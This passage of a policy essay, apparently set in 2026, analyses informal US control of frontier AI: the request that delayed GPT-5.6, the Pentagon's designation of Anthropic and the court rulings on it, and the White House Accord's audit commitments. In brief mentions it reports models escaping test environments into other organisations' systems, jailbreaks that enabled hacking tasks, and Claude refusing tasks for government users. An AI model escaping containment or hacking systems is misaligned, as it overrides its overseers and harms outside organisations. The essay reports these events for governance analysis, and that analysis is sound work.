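These figures are illustrative assumptions. OpenAI has published neither its losses from the delay nor its estimate of the risk. But a shutdown probably costs more per day than a delay, because it takes a working product away from customers who have already built on it. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* describes the disruption among Anthropic's customers, and one of them sued the government. OpenAI also kept some business during its delay, since about 20 companies were using the model.

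OpenAI also could not have known in late June that Anthropic's shutdown would end after 18 days. If it feared a shutdown twice as long, at twice the daily cost, a risk of about 18 percent would have been enough to make waiting cheaper.

Refusal would look more attractive if the calculation included the risk that a company that complies is shut down anyway, and the chance that compliance invites further requests. OpenAI evidently worried about further requests, because it said firmly that the process should be temporary. A court might also have lifted a shutdown early. Harlan gave the distributors that answer in *Bantam Books*, but a bookseller who loses one title while waiting for a judge is in a much easier position than a developer that loses its main product.

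The Anthropic case showed that officials were willing to impose a shutdown, which made every later request harder to refuse. It could therefore influence OpenAI without any threat from the administration.

### Licensing in practice, or a sensible stopgap

Several critics think these requests already amount to a licensing system. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Fortune that the government was reusing existing legal powers to build "a backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, argues that the United States has had an informal licensing regime since Mythos, with no consistent rules. Critics also warn of favouritism, and the regulation test includes a question on reasons and appeals because of that risk.

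Informal licensing may also change how companies compete. Chilson, a former acting chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, warned in Bloomberg Law that companies would spend their effort on political favours instead of better products. The week before GPT-5.6 came out, news reports said that OpenAI had proposed giving the government a 5 percent stake in the company. Altman said the reports contained many inaccuracies and that government shareholdings were irrelevant to the right approach to regulation. Even if he is right, suspicions of political favours are hard to dispel when officials decide release dates in private.

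The best argument for informal requests is that they are fast. GPT-5.6 reached the public 13 days after its preview began, far less time than an agency needs to write a rule. Officials could also tailor their request to one model instead of relying on a definition that might soon be outdated. OpenAI described the arrangement as a bridge to the framework that the June order required by August. Asad Ramzanali, a technology official under Biden, told Axios that, "given where things are", the administration's efforts were right for both the companies and the government, though he thought the country should never have reached this position.

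Speed is a good reason to ask companies before a rule exists, but it hardly justifies keeping the request, the criteria and the test results private. Officials could have published a one-page explanation on the same day without delaying anything. The claim that this was a stopgap also became weaker in August, when the administration finished its framework and declined to publish it.

Altman's own comparison supports the critics. He told CNBC that people should be able to use AI the way they board an aircraft, without wondering whether someone has done the safety work. Passengers can do that largely because regulators certify aircraft against published standards, and a manufacturer cannot sell an airliner on the basis of an informal conversation with a cabinet secretary.

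The critics do overstate how closely the system resembles licensing, because no law barred OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.6 without permission. A developer with more money, a less dangerous model or more willingness to take risks might have refused without serious consequences. No developer is known to have tried, so any estimate of the system's strength is a guess.

### Informal requests under the regulation test

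The GPT-5.6 request had a safety aim, since officials were worried about the model's hacking ability. The opposition to wider Mythos access was less clearly about safety, because the government also wanted to protect its own use of the model.

Neither request rested on a standard stated in advance. "Mythos-like" is a comparison with a model that most developers could not examine, and it does not specify how strong the safeguards must be. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to block the ones it knew about before launch, but the institute expected to find more like them. Yet the administration was content for the model to go on general sale, a few weeks after it had forced Fable 5 off the market over a jailbreak that Anthropic considered minor.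 Officials may have had good reasons for treating the two differently, such as OpenAI's repairs or Sol's slightly weaker hacking ability, but no published standard explains the difference.

Coverage was case by case, and the known requests went to OpenAI and Anthropic. Judged only by law, the requests also fail on compulsion and consequences, although the calculation above suggests that a company may act as if it could be compelled. They do best on verification, because CAISI tested GPT-5.6 and Altman thought the work was good, but the results are not public.

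Informal requests are weakest at providing reasons and a way to appeal. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic was at least a decision that a judge could review. If the White House neither approved nor disapproved GPT-5.6, OpenAI would have had no official decision to appeal.

The request narrowed the launch to about 20 customers and probably delayed the public release, though OpenAI might have staggered it somewhat anyway. The request's effect on the safeguards is much less certain. Four private testing firms had begun work on 3 June, three weeks before the request became public, and by 26 June OpenAI had reported using more than 700,000 hours of GPU time on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. One attack, which the system card credits OpenAI's own testing with finding, succeeded on 10 percent of hacking tasks at first and on none after repairs. Some of Altman's "many changes" may well have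 come from CAISI, but without a list of them, outsiders cannot tell whether the government made the model safer or mainly delayed it.

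## Government purchasing as a lever

A government that buys AI models can put its demands into a contract and refuse to buy from a developer that won't sign, so it does not have to rely on requests like the one it made to OpenAI. In 2026 the Pentagon went well beyond these measures with Anthropic. The company sued, and two courts reached opposite results.

### How a customer controls a supplier

A contract can specify what a product must do, how the supplier must secure it and how the buyer may use it. If the supplier objects, the buyer can go elsewhere, and federal agencies have wide freedom to choose their suppliers. A supply-chain risk designation also affects other companies. A contractor may have to stop using the supplier's software in its government work, even if it is happy with the software.

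None of this requires a new law or a published rule, so the government can use its purchasing power quickly. But contract terms apply only to what the government buys, so a developer can leave the version it sells to the public unchanged. Industry-wide regulation could cover both versions, as well as developers with no government customers.

### Two restrictions Anthropic would not drop

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which ruled for Anthropic in August, recounts a mostly undisputed history. The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

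Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were already looser than its terms for the public. The Pentagon could use Claude to conduct offensive cyber operations and analyze foreign intelligence, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing these limits.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a technical safety argument about autonomous warfare, telling Under Secretary Emil Michael that Claude could not yet carry it out reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be. Anthropic's objection on surveillance was closer to a civil-liberties argument, that AI makes things possible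 that existing law did not anticipate.

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. The Pentagon said it wanted neither mass surveillance nor autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to the radio station WFMD. If so, the dispute was mainly about who would make the final decision on which uses were allowed.

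Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but he gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or the Pentagon might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. This account comes from Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, and the government did not dispute it in court.

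Hegseth threatened to use the act, but there is no sign that he used it. Biden had used it only to make developers report on their work. Hegseth's two threats contradicted each other, because one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated it as essential.

Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. He called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and threatened it with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help with the transition.

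About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation on X and added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this ban would have stopped a firm that sold boots to the army from using Claude for its accounts. *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”* (Mortlock, Mosman and Levine, 2026) noted that neither post cited any legal authority. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute supported the ban on commercial activity.

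The negotiations continued anyway. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received formal notice of its designation, Michael emailed Amodei to say he thought they were "very close".

### One company, two designations

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two statutes, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief. Both powers are obscure, and Lawfare, a publication on national-security law, knew of only one earlier publicly reported use of either, in September 2025.

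| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 concern about attacks on Pentagon systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might cause harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system | Sabotage or otherwise manipulate an information-technology product |
| Court | Federal district court in northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
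| Result | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Upheld 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

The difference in wording is important. "Adversary" suggests an enemy, while "any person" can include an American supplier with no hostile intent.

In court, the Justice Department described the section 3252 designation as much narrower than Hegseth's post. Contractors could still use Claude in work for other customers, and under a general licence they could use it to write software for a Pentagon national security system, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, from the law firm Wiley.

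### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin blocked the two orders and the section 3252 designation in March, and on 27 August she ruled them unlawful. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech, and the Fifth Amendment by denying it a fair chance to respond beforehand.

The retaliation finding depended on motive, and the government had to show that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused the contract terms quietly. Lin noted that the restrictions had been in place for two years without anyone at the Pentagon recording a supply-chain concern, and that the sanctions came the day after Amodei's public refusal. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo in which Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

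The memo warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic's staff testified that the company cannot access a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and that the Pentagon tests each new model before using it. The government did not dispute this, but argued that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version. Lin replied that many suppliers of military software could try the same thing, and that nothing suggested Anthropic would. She also doubted that officials feared sabotage, since the administration was discussing uses of Mythos with the company by April.

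Lin read section 3252 as a law against covert acts, so it would not cover a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. She also found that Hegseth had skipped required steps. He had not seriously considered less intrusive measures, and his risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract, rather than from the under secretary for intelligence, as the regulations required.

Lin's ruling distinguished between the government's roles as buyer and regulator. Courts give the government more freedom to react to a contractor's speech when it uses its "contractual power", for instance by ending a contract. Lin held that the measures against Anthropic went beyond that, because the government barred the company from all federal work and told private firms to boycott it. She thought officials wanted to make an example of Anthropic to deter others, and wrote that "broader regulation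 of activity is a classic exercise of sovereign power". In her view, the Pentagon had gone from acting as a customer to governing the industry, which it had no legal authority to do.

The Pentagon could still stop buying Claude. Lin also rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump's order violated the constitutional separation of powers. A week after the ruling, Michael said that Anthropic was still a designated supply-chain risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). The section 4713 designation could remain in place because Lin's case did not cover it.

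### The appeals ruling

Only the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) can review a section 4713 exclusion. In April, it refused to block the designation while the case went on, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026). The Pentagon then reaffirmed the designation in early June. Anthropic complained that it had not heard of this sooner, according to *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* (Miller, 2026).

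The D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, focused on restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude, which had more than once stopped the model from doing tasks for government users. A recent dispute over whether Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude in an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure that the model would work when needed.

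Katsas rejected both constitutional claims. The statute lets an agency delay notice for urgent national security reasons, and he found that the Pentagon had informed Anthropic promptly and then given it a fair chance to object. On free speech, he held that the Pentagon excluded the company because it refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because it supported AI regulation.

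The two rulings can coexist because they interpret different statutes, but their accounts of why the Pentagon acted are much harder to reconcile. Lin was also ruling on the insulting posts by Trump and Hegseth, whereas the appeals court was reviewing the exclusion under section 4713.

The evidence that Claude was unreliable in military use looks fairly thin. One refusal that the government cited in California happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix it. An Anthropic executive had questioned one military use of Claude in a conversation with a contractor, but Amodei told the Pentagon before the sanctions that the company had no objection. Still, a commander has a serious problem if a model declines a task in the middle of an operation, whether or not the developer meant harm.

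Judge Karen Henderson dissented over how the act's definition of a supply-chain risk applied to Anthropic, according to Krumins and Ligon's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Others have criticised the majority on the same point. Frazier, in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, when Congress's own statements describe different threats. CCIA, a technology trade association, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors now face more uncertainty about what counts as a risk.

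On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. The exclusion stands while the court considers the request, which it had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026) predicted that day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

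### Who should decide how the military uses a model

Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon's other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department. This position has a good democratic argument behind it, since voters can remove a president who misuses the armed forces but have no say in who runs Anthropic. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business. He objects to a supplier that stays in a critical role while keeping control over lawful military uses.

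Michael also claimed that in a December 2025 meeting Anthropic offered to make exceptions to its limits if the Pentagon phoned to request them in real time. If he described the offer fairly, no officer could rely on getting an exception when planning an operation. Amodei said in a public statement that the Pentagon makes military decisions and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

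These are strong reasons for the Pentagon to buy a different model but weaker reasons for a designation, because Hegseth said he had many other vendors and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with a transition. The government's best reply is that Claude might still reach military systems inside a contractor's product. Lin thought ordinary procurement rules could deal with that, and noted that Michael's memo had not mentioned it. Lawfare's early analysis similarly accepted that Claude raised real concerns about reliability but found serious legal problems in Trump and Hegseth's response.

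Critics say the government punished a company for keeping a safety restriction. Even by the D.C. Circuit's account, Anthropic lost its place in the Pentagon's supply chain because it would not give up its limits. Companies routinely lose contracts over disagreements about terms, so the charge of punishment depends on how far the sanctions went beyond that. Anthropic estimated that the sanctions together would cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and several billion dollars in 2026. Those are the company's own figures, but more than a hundred of its business customers had contacted it with worries about the sanctions.

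### The sanctions as regulation

The sanctions do badly on the first criterion for safety regulation, which is their aim. The Pentagon had a safety concern of a kind, since soldiers could die if their software failed. But it was worried that Claude would refuse a task, while the restriction on autonomous weapons addressed the danger that Claude would do the task badly. A safety regulator would have wanted to know whether the model could identify targets reliably, but Hegseth's demand would have removed the restriction either way. If Lin was right about the motive, even the Pentagon's concern about refusals was largely a pretext.

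The Pentagon stated its "any lawful use" requirement in advance, and it applied to every AI supplier. But Hegseth first raised the possibility of a designation at the meeting on 24 February, three days before Anthropic's deadline, and he designated only Anthropic. The consequences were severe, but the Pentagon could not compel the company to change its terms without something like the Defense Production Act. Verification was mixed, because the Pentagon and outside cloud providers tested Claude before using it, but the official who assessed Anthropic as a supplier was also negotiating with it.

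Anthropic has had more explanation of the designations, and more opportunity to appeal them, than it had with the June export-control order, because two courts have examined the government's written case. But it learned the factual basis for the section 3252 designation only after it sued.

The July 2025 order against "woke AI" in federal purchasing was a more conventional use of buying power, because the government announced to all companies selling language models to agencies that their models must be accurate and ideologically neutral. But the order mainly targeted political slant, so it is not much closer to safety regulation.

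The sanctions did not get Anthropic to drop its two restrictions, but they may have had more influence on other companies. In a brief supporting Anthropic, 38 people who work on AI said that the sanctions discouraged professional debate about the technology's risks. Any developer considering similar limits on military use now knows that it could face similar sanctions.

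## Signed pledges and the White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a safety pledge without penalties, with President Trump. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it four days after a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of his company. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said he was seeing "tremendous self-policing", according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

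Jensen Huang signed the accord for Nvidia, Elon Musk for xAI, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Sundar Pichai for Google and Greg Brockman for OpenAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos were at the White House lunch where the others agreed to the text (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). By early December Microsoft had signed another pledge, the Dumfries House Principles, so a general dislike of pledges does not explain its absence. Those ten principles grew out of a meeting between AI developers and King Charles III (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*).

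Zuckerberg was the Accord's main author. He had the idea after talking to House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner the week before, and circulated a draft before the lunch. Huang gathered support among the guests, and he and administration officials helped shape the text. Industries often draft their own codes but are unlikely to include fines in them.

The companies had reasons to act quickly. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed that their models got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in mid-September, 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The midterm elections were also five weeks away.

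### The four commitments

The Accord is under 400 words long (New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026)). It also goes by the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) follows the wording closely. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models is to have "four layers of controls and audits":

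1. Internal controls monitor the models' capabilities and alignment (whether they pursue the aims their developer intended) during training and deployment. The controls deal with areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They must also ensure that models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team, which the company must "empower", ensures that the controls, monitoring and detection operate as intended and that someone fixes any problems.
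3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are operating as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the teams running the controls and from the internal and external auditors. It oversees their work and ensures that problems are fixed.

The first commitment fills a gap because controls that operate during training might catch incidents like the Hugging Face attack, while testing under the June executive order happens too late to catch them.

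The second depends on what "empower" means, because the Accord does not specify whether the internal team can stop a training run or delay a launch. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored security concerns its staff had raised months before the Hugging Face attack. If the report is right, OpenAI already had people who could see the danger but lacked the authority to make the company act on it.

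None of the four commitments sets a level of risk at which a company must stop. The companies promise to fix problems, but they decide what counts as a problem and when they have fixed it.

The signatories wrote that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." They promised to carry out the controls and audits whether or not the law required them. They also agreed to meet regularly and update their standards as models became more capable.

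### The deadlines of 3 December

The original text had no dates. Trump said at first that about ten people might "watch over the whole enterprise". The White House then set up the Super Intelligence Force, which adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). One of its vice chairs, Emil Michael, negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon and wrote the memo justifying the company's designation. He now helps oversee all six signatories while still in a legal dispute with one of them, Anthropic.

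On 3 December, the task force and the companies agreed on the first deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The fifth deadline is less firm, because the White House said the companies "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by 31 January to review compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

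The Accord's timetable is odd because a company may hire its auditor a month before it has any minimum standards to audit. A company that does not yet have an independent safety committee could also hire its auditor before the committee first meets, which would leave the choice to the managers whose work the auditor will examine. In companies listed on American stock exchanges, the law has the board's audit committee, rather than the managers, hire the financial auditor.

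The Accord and the deadlines leave several important terms open. They set no date for finishing an audit, as Stan points out, so a company could meet the deadline by hiring an auditor on 31 December and give it no work until summer. They also set no common standard for the audits, no qualifications for auditors, and no rules on how often an auditor must return or who outside the company sees the results.

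The auditor's job is also unclear. The White House's statement describes it as "to monitor model safety", but under the Accord the auditor assesses whether a company's controls work. Monitoring models requires continuous access and technical staff, while much of the work of assessing controls could be done by reading documents and interviewing employees. The companies could choose the less demanding interpretation and still plausibly claim to have kept their word.

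### What makes an audit real

An audit is useful if it could produce findings the company does not want, and if those findings reach someone who can act on them. The auditor therefore needs independence, access to what it is auditing and a standard to judge it against, and the findings need to be published in some form.

The best evidence on auditor independence comes from a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. These auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, randomly assigned some plants to a new system. The auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, the researchers assigned each auditor to a plant at random, and other inspectors rechecked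 some of the readings. Auditors in the new system reported far more truthfully, and the plants cut their pollution.

The Accord calls for an "independent" auditor but lets the company choose and pay that auditor, much as the old system in Gujarat did. An auditor caught covering up for one of the signatories, which are large and famous, would lose its reputation, and that offers some protection. But frontier AI auditors have few possible clients, and one that offends any of six companies could lose a large part of its future business. Financial auditing had a similar problem until 2002, when Congress created a public board to inspect the auditors of listed companies, but AI auditing has no such body.

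How much an auditor can find out depends on access. Checking the controls on a frontier model may require unreleased versions, versions without safeguards, records of how the model behaves inside the company and private conversations with staff. Developers have legitimate reasons to limit this access, because each person who has it is another possible route for theft. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) treats access to sensitive information as one of four main choices in designing an internal audit, along with the audit's scope, its frequency and the use of outside staff. The trade-off is sharper for external auditors. The Accord contains no terms of access, so each company will negotiate its own.

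The Accord's standard is that controls should be "operating as intended", meaning as the company intended. If a developer decides to review 1 percent of its agents' activity for signs of hacking, an auditor could confirm that it does so reliably and on time without asking whether 1 percent is enough. The minimum standards due in January are also internal. They could be demanding, and the regular meetings might eventually produce a common version, but for now the company with the least ambitious controls may find its audit the easiest to pass.

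Under the Accord, the auditor reports to the board committee. The signatories wrote that the four layers would give customers and the public confidence in the technology, but they did not promise to show either group any findings. Publishing the full report would be unwise, since it might describe flaws that attackers could use before anyone fixed them. Publishing a summary and sending the complete report to a government body would solve most of the problem.

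Of these four conditions, the Accord mentions independence but does not ensure it, and it leaves the other three to the companies. A conscientious company could still arrange an excellent audit, but outsiders would struggle to tell it from a nominal one, so the company would get little public credit for the extra expense.

### Earlier pledges

American developers had made similar promises twice before. In July 2023 seven companies agreed to the commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), and eight more signed a second round that September (White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023)). In May 2024 sixteen companies, some from outside the United States, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul (AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024)). METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025)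 reports that four more joined later.

| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | The Accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main content | Red-team tests, protection of unreleased model weights, sharing of information about risks, public reports on capabilities, labels for AI-generated content | A published safety framework with thresholds for intolerable risk | Internal controls, an internal team, an external auditor, a board committee |
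| Promise to stop | None | Not to develop or deploy a model if its risks cannot be kept below the thresholds | None |
| Role for outsiders | External red-teaming | Companies explain what part outsiders play, if any | An independent auditor or evaluator |
| Timing | In force until regulation covers substantially the same issues | Frameworks due by the Paris summit of February 2025 | First deadlines in December 2026 and January 2027 |
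| Follow-up | Biden's compulsory reporting duty three months later, which Trump repealed in 2025 | Twelve companies had published frameworks by March 2025 | A White House task force |

The companies explicitly meant the 2023 texts to last only until regulation replaced them. The Accord is more cautious about its successor, saying only that a law "may make sense".

The Seoul commitments were stronger than the Accord on the most important point, because they included a condition under which a company would not build or release a model. The Accord is stronger on verification, because its signatories must bring in an auditor. Under the Seoul commitments, a company could comply by explaining that no outsider was involved in its assessments.

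Seoul also shows that a date helps. Publishing a framework was a specific task with a deadline, and anyone could check whether a company had done it. Hiring an auditor by 31 December has the same advantage. It is much harder to check whether the controls are any good. (Researchers have scored how well companies kept the earlier promises, with mixed results.)

### When pledges work in other industries

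The chemical industry launched its Responsible Care programme in the United States in the late 1980s, after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members of the main trade association had to adopt codes on pollution, safety and relations with the public. For most of the programme's first decade, the association neither required outside checks nor punished members that ignored the codes.

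King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with other American chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. They measured performance by the toxic releases that plants had to report to the government, weighted by toxicity and adjusted for plant size and type. Members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that some companies had probably joined for the reputation and then done little, and that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions. The comparison cannot rule out every other difference between the two groups, but it does not support the idea that a signature alone improves conduct.

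Some evidence also favours the programme. *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) found that participation substantially reduced accidents at chemical plants. One likely explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own property and makes the news, while routine pollution mostly harms other people. AI developers may similarly work harder to prevent failures that embarrass them, such as a model hacking another company, than to prevent harms that would fall almost entirely on outsiders.

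*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) studied industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had voluntarily reported their own violations to the Environmental Protection Agency and committed to policing their own compliance, in return for lower penalties. The study compared their later compliance with that of similar plants that had made no such commitment. Plants were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and less likely if they had committed under an explicit threat of sanctions or had a poor compliance record.

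These results raise doubts about the Accord. The plants that kept their promises already had inspectors and binding limits, and Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation cannot replace ordinary enforcement. No federal inspector monitors AI developers in this way. Nobody is known to have explicitly threatened the companies to make them sign, but all of them had seen the government force Anthropic's models off the market in June.

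The nuclear industry is the most encouraging example. American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, a few months after the accident at Three Mile Island. The institute sends experienced engineers to inspect each plant, then grades the plant and shares the grade with the heads of the other utilities. The grade also affects the utility's insurance premiums. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a case study that draws heavily on interviews, credits the institute with greatly improving how utilities ran their plants. Rees had no comparison group, and the government had tightened its own rules after the accident, so he could not isolate the institute's effect.

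Even this system needed government backing. The institute criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting the changes it wanted. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission found operators asleep on duty and shut the plant. The institute's pressure on the owner's board helped bring about a change of leadership only after the shutdown.

The institute does not publish its plant reports, so secrecy does not necessarily ruin self-regulation. But other utilities, insurers and a regulator with the power to close plants have all had ways to learn how a plant is doing. So far, the Accord gives comparable information only to a company's own board. Nuclear utilities also had an unusually strong common interest, because another serious accident anywhere might have ended the industry. Most were local monopolies that did not compete for customers. AI developers may share some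 of the fear that an accident would end their industry, but they compete directly, and a company that delays a model for safety may lose business to one that does not.

### The case for the Accord and against it

Zuckerberg told reporters that the Accord was "a start" and not the only thing the companies would ever do. Huang said there was no conflict between innovation and safety. Some outsiders were sympathetic. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the Accord was meant to balance regulation with the freedom companies need, including freedom to make models safer. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the Accord in many ways a positive step that leaves other questions unanswered.

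The comparison with SB 53 supports the Accord better than most of the arguments its defenders made in public. California's legislators dropped mandatory audits from that law, but the Accord's signatories have promised to hire auditors by the end of 2026. If they do so and take the work seriously, the public will get something from the pledge that the strongest American statute then in force does not require.

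Trump gave a weaker defence, saying it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" because they are so complex. That objection to a government inspector would also apply to the external auditors in his own Accord, and CAISI has been examining such models since the Biden administration. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain frontier AI development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

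Critics object mainly that the companies are still judging themselves. Robin Jia, a computer scientist also at the University of Southern California, doubted that anyone should put "so much faith in self-policing" after the summer's hacking incidents, and expected the consequences of such incidents to grow as models improved. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, said that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Rugaber and colleagues add that companies were already taking some of the promised steps in some form, or had previously committed to them.

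The political relationship between the parties is another reason for doubt. Brockman, who signed for OpenAI, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump. There is no evidence that the donation influenced the Accord, but an administration that oversees its donors' promises in private will struggle to prove that it is strict with them.

Amodei, one of the six signatories, was more guarded than the other executives. He said that the technology had "very real risks" and that how to address them was "still under discussion".

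### The Accord under the regulation test

The Accord aims at safety, and more broadly than the June order, since it deals with biological and chemical threats and with models that act in ways their developers did not intend. But it sets out only four kinds of arrangement and leaves each company to write the standards itself.

The Accord has better coverage than the case-by-case requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, because it applies the same four promises to five major frontier developers and Nvidia. But it is voluntary. Companies can decline to sign, as Microsoft and Amazon did, and signatories can withdraw. The Accord gives no official the power to make them stay or keep their promises.

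The Accord could contribute most through independent verification. An auditor with good access could check a company's conduct during training, which neither CAISI's tests nor SB 53 reliably does. Whether auditors will do this depends on contracts the companies have not yet disclosed.

The Accord provides no consequences for a breach, but other law might. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers by breaking public promises, although Trump did not include it in his list of agencies that would deal with misuse of AI. California's SB 53 offers a more direct route because it requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks. If a company wrote the Accord's controls into its framework, the state's Attorney General could enforce them. The Accord does not require companies to do this, and their lawyers might well advise against it.

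The question about reasons and appeals barely applies, because the task force makes no binding decisions under the Accord. But if it privately told a company that its auditor or controls were inadequate, the company would have no procedure for contesting that view, and the public might never hear of it.

It is too early to judge the effect, since the first deadline is 31 December. Hiring an auditor would be a small change. If a company delayed or altered a model because of what its auditor found, that would be better evidence of an effect. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns in September, but that was the day before Brockman signed.

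## National security as the reason for intervening

The Accord covers a wider range of risks than the administration's other measures, yet Trump put his Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of following it up. Officials have justified most of their interventions since April 2026 on national security grounds, and this choice fits that pattern. The law firm McDermott makes the same point about the June order in *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*.

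Governments that treat AI safety as a security matter ask mainly what a hostile state, a terrorist or a criminal could do with a model, and they make defence, intelligence and export-control officials responsible for preventing it. A broader approach would also cover what a model might do by mistake, on its own initiative or to the person using it. Scholars of international relations use the term "securitisation" for presenting an issue as a threat so grave that it justifies going outside ordinary politics.

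### Which dangers count

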